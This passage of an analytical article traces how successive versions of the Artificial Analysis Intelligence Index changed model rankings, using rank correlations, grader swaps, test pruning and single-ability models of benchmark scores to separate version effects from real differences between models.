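| Version | Date | Main changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Added tests of office work, factual knowledge and physics research; dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and a mathematics contest | Version effect |
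| 4.1 | 16 June | Harder versions of three agent tests; dropped a test of following instructions | Version effect |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New AI graders for three tests; corrected tasks and grading for a banking test | Mostly grading |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; dropped GPQA; fixed the grading of two tests | Mostly version effect |
| 4.3 | 7 September | Replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 4.0 | Version effect |
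| 4.3.1 | September | Newer AI judges for two tests | Grading |
| 4.3.2 | September | New formula for turning judges' verdicts into ratings | Version effect |
| 5.0 | 27 October | Two new tests, three upgraded, three removed | Version effect |
| 5.0.1 | November | Regraded the physics test | Grading |

The index has since reached version 5.0.2. Version 4.3.2 counts as a version effect, as Hugging Face's normalisation does, because it changed only the arithmetic and left the answers and verdicts the same.

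Artificial Analysis says it made the changes mainly because some tests had become too easy to separate the leading models and because companies can tune their models to public tests. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the index in version 4.1 and 60% in version 5.0. None of the ten tests in January's index remains in its original form.

### Scores before and after a change

When the company changes the index, it rescores the models on its site, so the old scores are mostly found in other people's copies. The researcher Sebastian Raschka lists scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 side by side in a gallery of model designs. Raschka (2026) warns that a difference in scores between versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

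The table lists models with published scores from before and after a change to the index. The version 3.0 scores come from Aigazine and the first version 4.0 scores from The Decoder, both news sites. The early June scores come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), except Kimi K2.6's, which comes from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). The 3 September scores come from Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), which quotes Artificial Analysis. The rest come directly from Artificial Analysis.

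| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | GPT-5.2 (highest effort) | 73 | 50 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 |
| | MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |
| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
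| | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |

With the January release, Gemini 3 Pro went from three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 to one point behind. The new lead is too small to mean much, since even published scores for the same model could differ by a point. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news report on the release, shows GPT-5.2 at 51, while The Decoder has 50. The four-point shift between Gemini and Claude is better evidence of a version effect than the change in order. Among these three models, one pair kept its order, one reversed and one had been tied, so Kendall's tau is 0. With only three models, tau is almost no evidence of how the rest of the board changed.

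The top three models stayed in the same order when the index changed to version 4.1. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4.2 points to 10, which is more than luck would explain if the earlier versions were about as noisy as version 5.0. Artificial Analysis gave half of the weight to the three upgraded agent tests, saying that they separated the best models better.

Not every gap widened, though. The top two lost about 5 points each. Gemini, MiniMax, Kimi and MiMo lost about 11, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 7.5, which moved it from last of the seven to a tie with MiniMax for fourth. The range among the five models below the top two narrowed from 5.7 points to about 4.

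Of the 21 pairs among these seven models, 17 kept their order and two reversed. The other two were tied before or after the change because the scores are rounded. Tau is (17 − 2) / 21 = 0.71, but could range from 0.62 to 0.81 depending on the unrounded scores of the tied pairs. The company's announcement gave new scores for only eight models, chosen because they did well on the new version, so tau for the whole board may be different.

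### Four days in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Under version 4.1.1 of the index, it scored 61, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed both Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Version 4.2 came out the next day, and Astra moved to second, 4 points ahead of Sol. By 7 September, under version 4.3, it was tied for first with Fable 5.1, 6 points ahead of Sol and 5 ahead of Muse Spark.

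Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough results on single tests to trace most of the 6 points.

| Test | Weight in 4.3 | Astra's lead over Sol | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, not guessing | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | About 90 rating points | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 points | 0.4 |
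| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |

These add up to 5.9 points (assuming version 4.3 converted the AA-Briefcase rating as version 5.0 did). About 3.4 points come from tests that entered the index on 4 or 7 September. AA-Omniscience was already in version 4.1.1, where Astra's better results on it would have been worth about 2 points, so Astra must have lost about as much on other tests. One was GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks on which Astra's rating was about 45 points below Sol's. That test's weight fell from 20% in version 4.1 to 10%.

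The four models in the last block of the table form six pairs. Three pairs kept their order, one reversed, and two were tied in one version but not the other, so tau is (3 − 1) / 6 = 0.33. The reversal and both ties involve Astra, and the other three models stayed in the same order.

Artificial Analysis revised the index one day after the index had placed OpenAI's new flagship level with the previous one, and this timing is open to an objection. People who see a ranking's results before deciding when to revise it may revise it mainly after results that look wrong, even if they do not wish to favour anyone. The revised ranking will then match people's expectations partly because of when it was revised.

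Artificial Analysis says it had been building version 5 for months and had deliberately held back updates during major launches, but that models were now improving too quickly to wait. Its announcement of version 4.3 said that each change "stands on its own merits". The new tests look harder and more realistic, but that doesn't settle the question of timing. Setting fixed dates for new versions would settle it, or publishing every model's scores on both versions for a few weeks.

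### New graders for the same tests

Of the versions in this history, 4.1.1 comes closest to changing only the grading. Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and a test of reading long documents each use an AI grader to decide whether a free-form answer matches the correct one. Artificial Analysis replaced the three graders with one newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgment. Most models' scores moved by less than a point. The largest rise was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2, and the same models stayed at the top.

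The three tests made up 30% of the index. If the new graders caused all of Muse Spark's rise, its average score on those tests went up by 9 points, so the old graders had probably been rejecting many of its correct answers. Hugging Face found the same kind of error in its mathematics checker.

Part of the rise may instead come from the banking test, which had 14% of the weight and got corrected tasks and a better grading program. The corrected tasks are a small version effect, and the company did not publish the two parts separately. It also did not publish a full table of scores from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot calculate a tau for it.

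A rise of 2.7 points can still change a model's rank. In Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the top six scores in mid-July were 60, 59, 57, 56, 55 and 54. With scores this close, a model that gained 2.7 points while its rivals' scores stayed the same could climb two or three places, even though its answers hadn't changed.

### Harder tests and wider gaps

Version 5.0 widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model (one its maker has released, or promised to release, for download) from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the best open-weights model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

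About 8.5 of the 12 points come from three tests that were new or upgraded. Kimi trails Opus 5.5 by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, 31 on HLE-Diamond and 16 on CritPt. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the company kept from version 4.3 of the index, Kimi has the highest score of any model. Much of the change in October was in what the index measured, but a reader who saw only the index might conclude that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

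One of the upgrades widens the gaps between scores simply by removing problems. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, and Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose two of those seven had scored 80% and 76% on the full set. Both lose the same 30 correct answers, so they score 65% and 58% on the remaining 40 problems. The gap grows by a factor of 70/40, from 4 points to 7, but the order stays the same.

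The noise in the gap grows by the same factor, so the shorter test separates the two models no better than the longer one did. The shorter test has more influence on the index, because its weight stayed at 10% while the gaps got bigger. Models outside the seven may gain from the removal, since they are no longer penalized for any of the 30 problems they failed.

The company's announcement doesn't list the old scores, so a tau for this change is not available either. There was probably at least one swap near the top. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached second place on 28 September, according to a headline in Artificial Analysis' *Articles*, but Astra is second in version 5.0.

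### How much of the index is one ability

Epoch AI calculated Spearman's rho between the model rankings of every two benchmarks in a set of 17, where each pair had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If a single ability determined all the scores, every test would rank the models in the same order, and reweighting the index could change the gaps between models but not their ranks.

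If scores follow a normal distribution, a rho of 0.73 means that about 23% of model pairs change order from one benchmark to another. The figure is about 20% for benchmarks in the same category and about 25% for benchmarks in different categories.

These correlations also give a rough idea of how much of the variation in an index comes from common ability. If a test score is the sum of one ability that all the tests share and a remainder specific to that test, the correlation between two typical tests equals the share of each test's variance that comes from the common ability, which would be about 73%. Averaging several tests cancels much of the remainder, so the share is higher for an index. For nine equally weighted tests, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a share of (9 × 0.73) / (1 + 8 × 0.73) = 0.96.

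That holds only for a field as wide as Epoch's, and Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates pushes the correlations up. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any test. If the scores in a closer group are 60% as spread out, while the part of each score specific to one test varies as much as before, the correlation between two tests drops to 1 − 0.27/0.36 = 0.25 by the Kelley and Otis formula from the first section. For a nine-test index, the common share is then 0.75, and a quarter of the variation among the models depends on which tests the makers chose.

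Epoch AI builds its own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on the assumption of a single ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which Google DeepMind funded. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% that equals 50% when capability and difficulty match. The method chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit the 1,324 known scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because different models' benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, much as Arena compares models through shared opponents.

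This formula predicts that a model with a higher C will score higher on every benchmark, so any rank reversal must come from the part of the scores it doesn't explain. On average, it explained 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40.

To test for specialisation, Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual score with its predicted score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

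General programming training, leaked solutions or a better scaffold would each raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified above the prediction, and the test can't distinguish between them. A gain from leaked solutions would disappear when an index replaced SWE-bench Verified with another benchmark.

Ho and colleagues also found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year. The top ten were therefore separated by little more than four months of progress. With so little difference in common ability, specialisation can easily determine their order.

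In *AI Cartography*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Hardy and colleagues estimate how model size and training choices shared by many models affect scores, separately from general ability and the quirks of single tests. After they allowed for general ability, scores on knowledge-heavy tests still rose strongly with size, while scores on reasoning tests rose much less. An index that gives more weight to factual knowledge will therefore tend to move large models up, even if no model has changed.

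### Why a tie is not equality

In version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Artificial Analysis publishes whole numbers, so the measured gap could have been almost a point. If version 4.3 was as noisy as version 5.0, the true gap could be about 3 points in either direction. To show that two models are practically equal, a tester has to choose the largest gap that would not matter and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit in both directions.

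The two models also had different strengths, though both scored 53. Fable scored higher on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while Astra led by 7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and was ahead on AutomationBench-AA. Buyers therefore have good reason to prefer Astra as an agent for command-line work and Fable for long office reports.

Two models that tie on an index can also differ widely on one kind of work. For example, a company might test two tied models on its own tasks, grade the results by hand and find one of them 17 points ahead.

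That result would not contradict the tie. Suppose that scores on the company's tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and that common ability accounts for 73% of the variance, as on a typical benchmark in Epoch's comparison. The gap between two models with equal common ability then has a standard deviation of 20 × √(2 × 0.27), or about 15 points, so a 17-point difference would be unremarkable.

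Some of the 17-point gap could also be luck, since hand grading limits how many tasks a tester can use. A company with different work might find a smaller gap or the opposite order.
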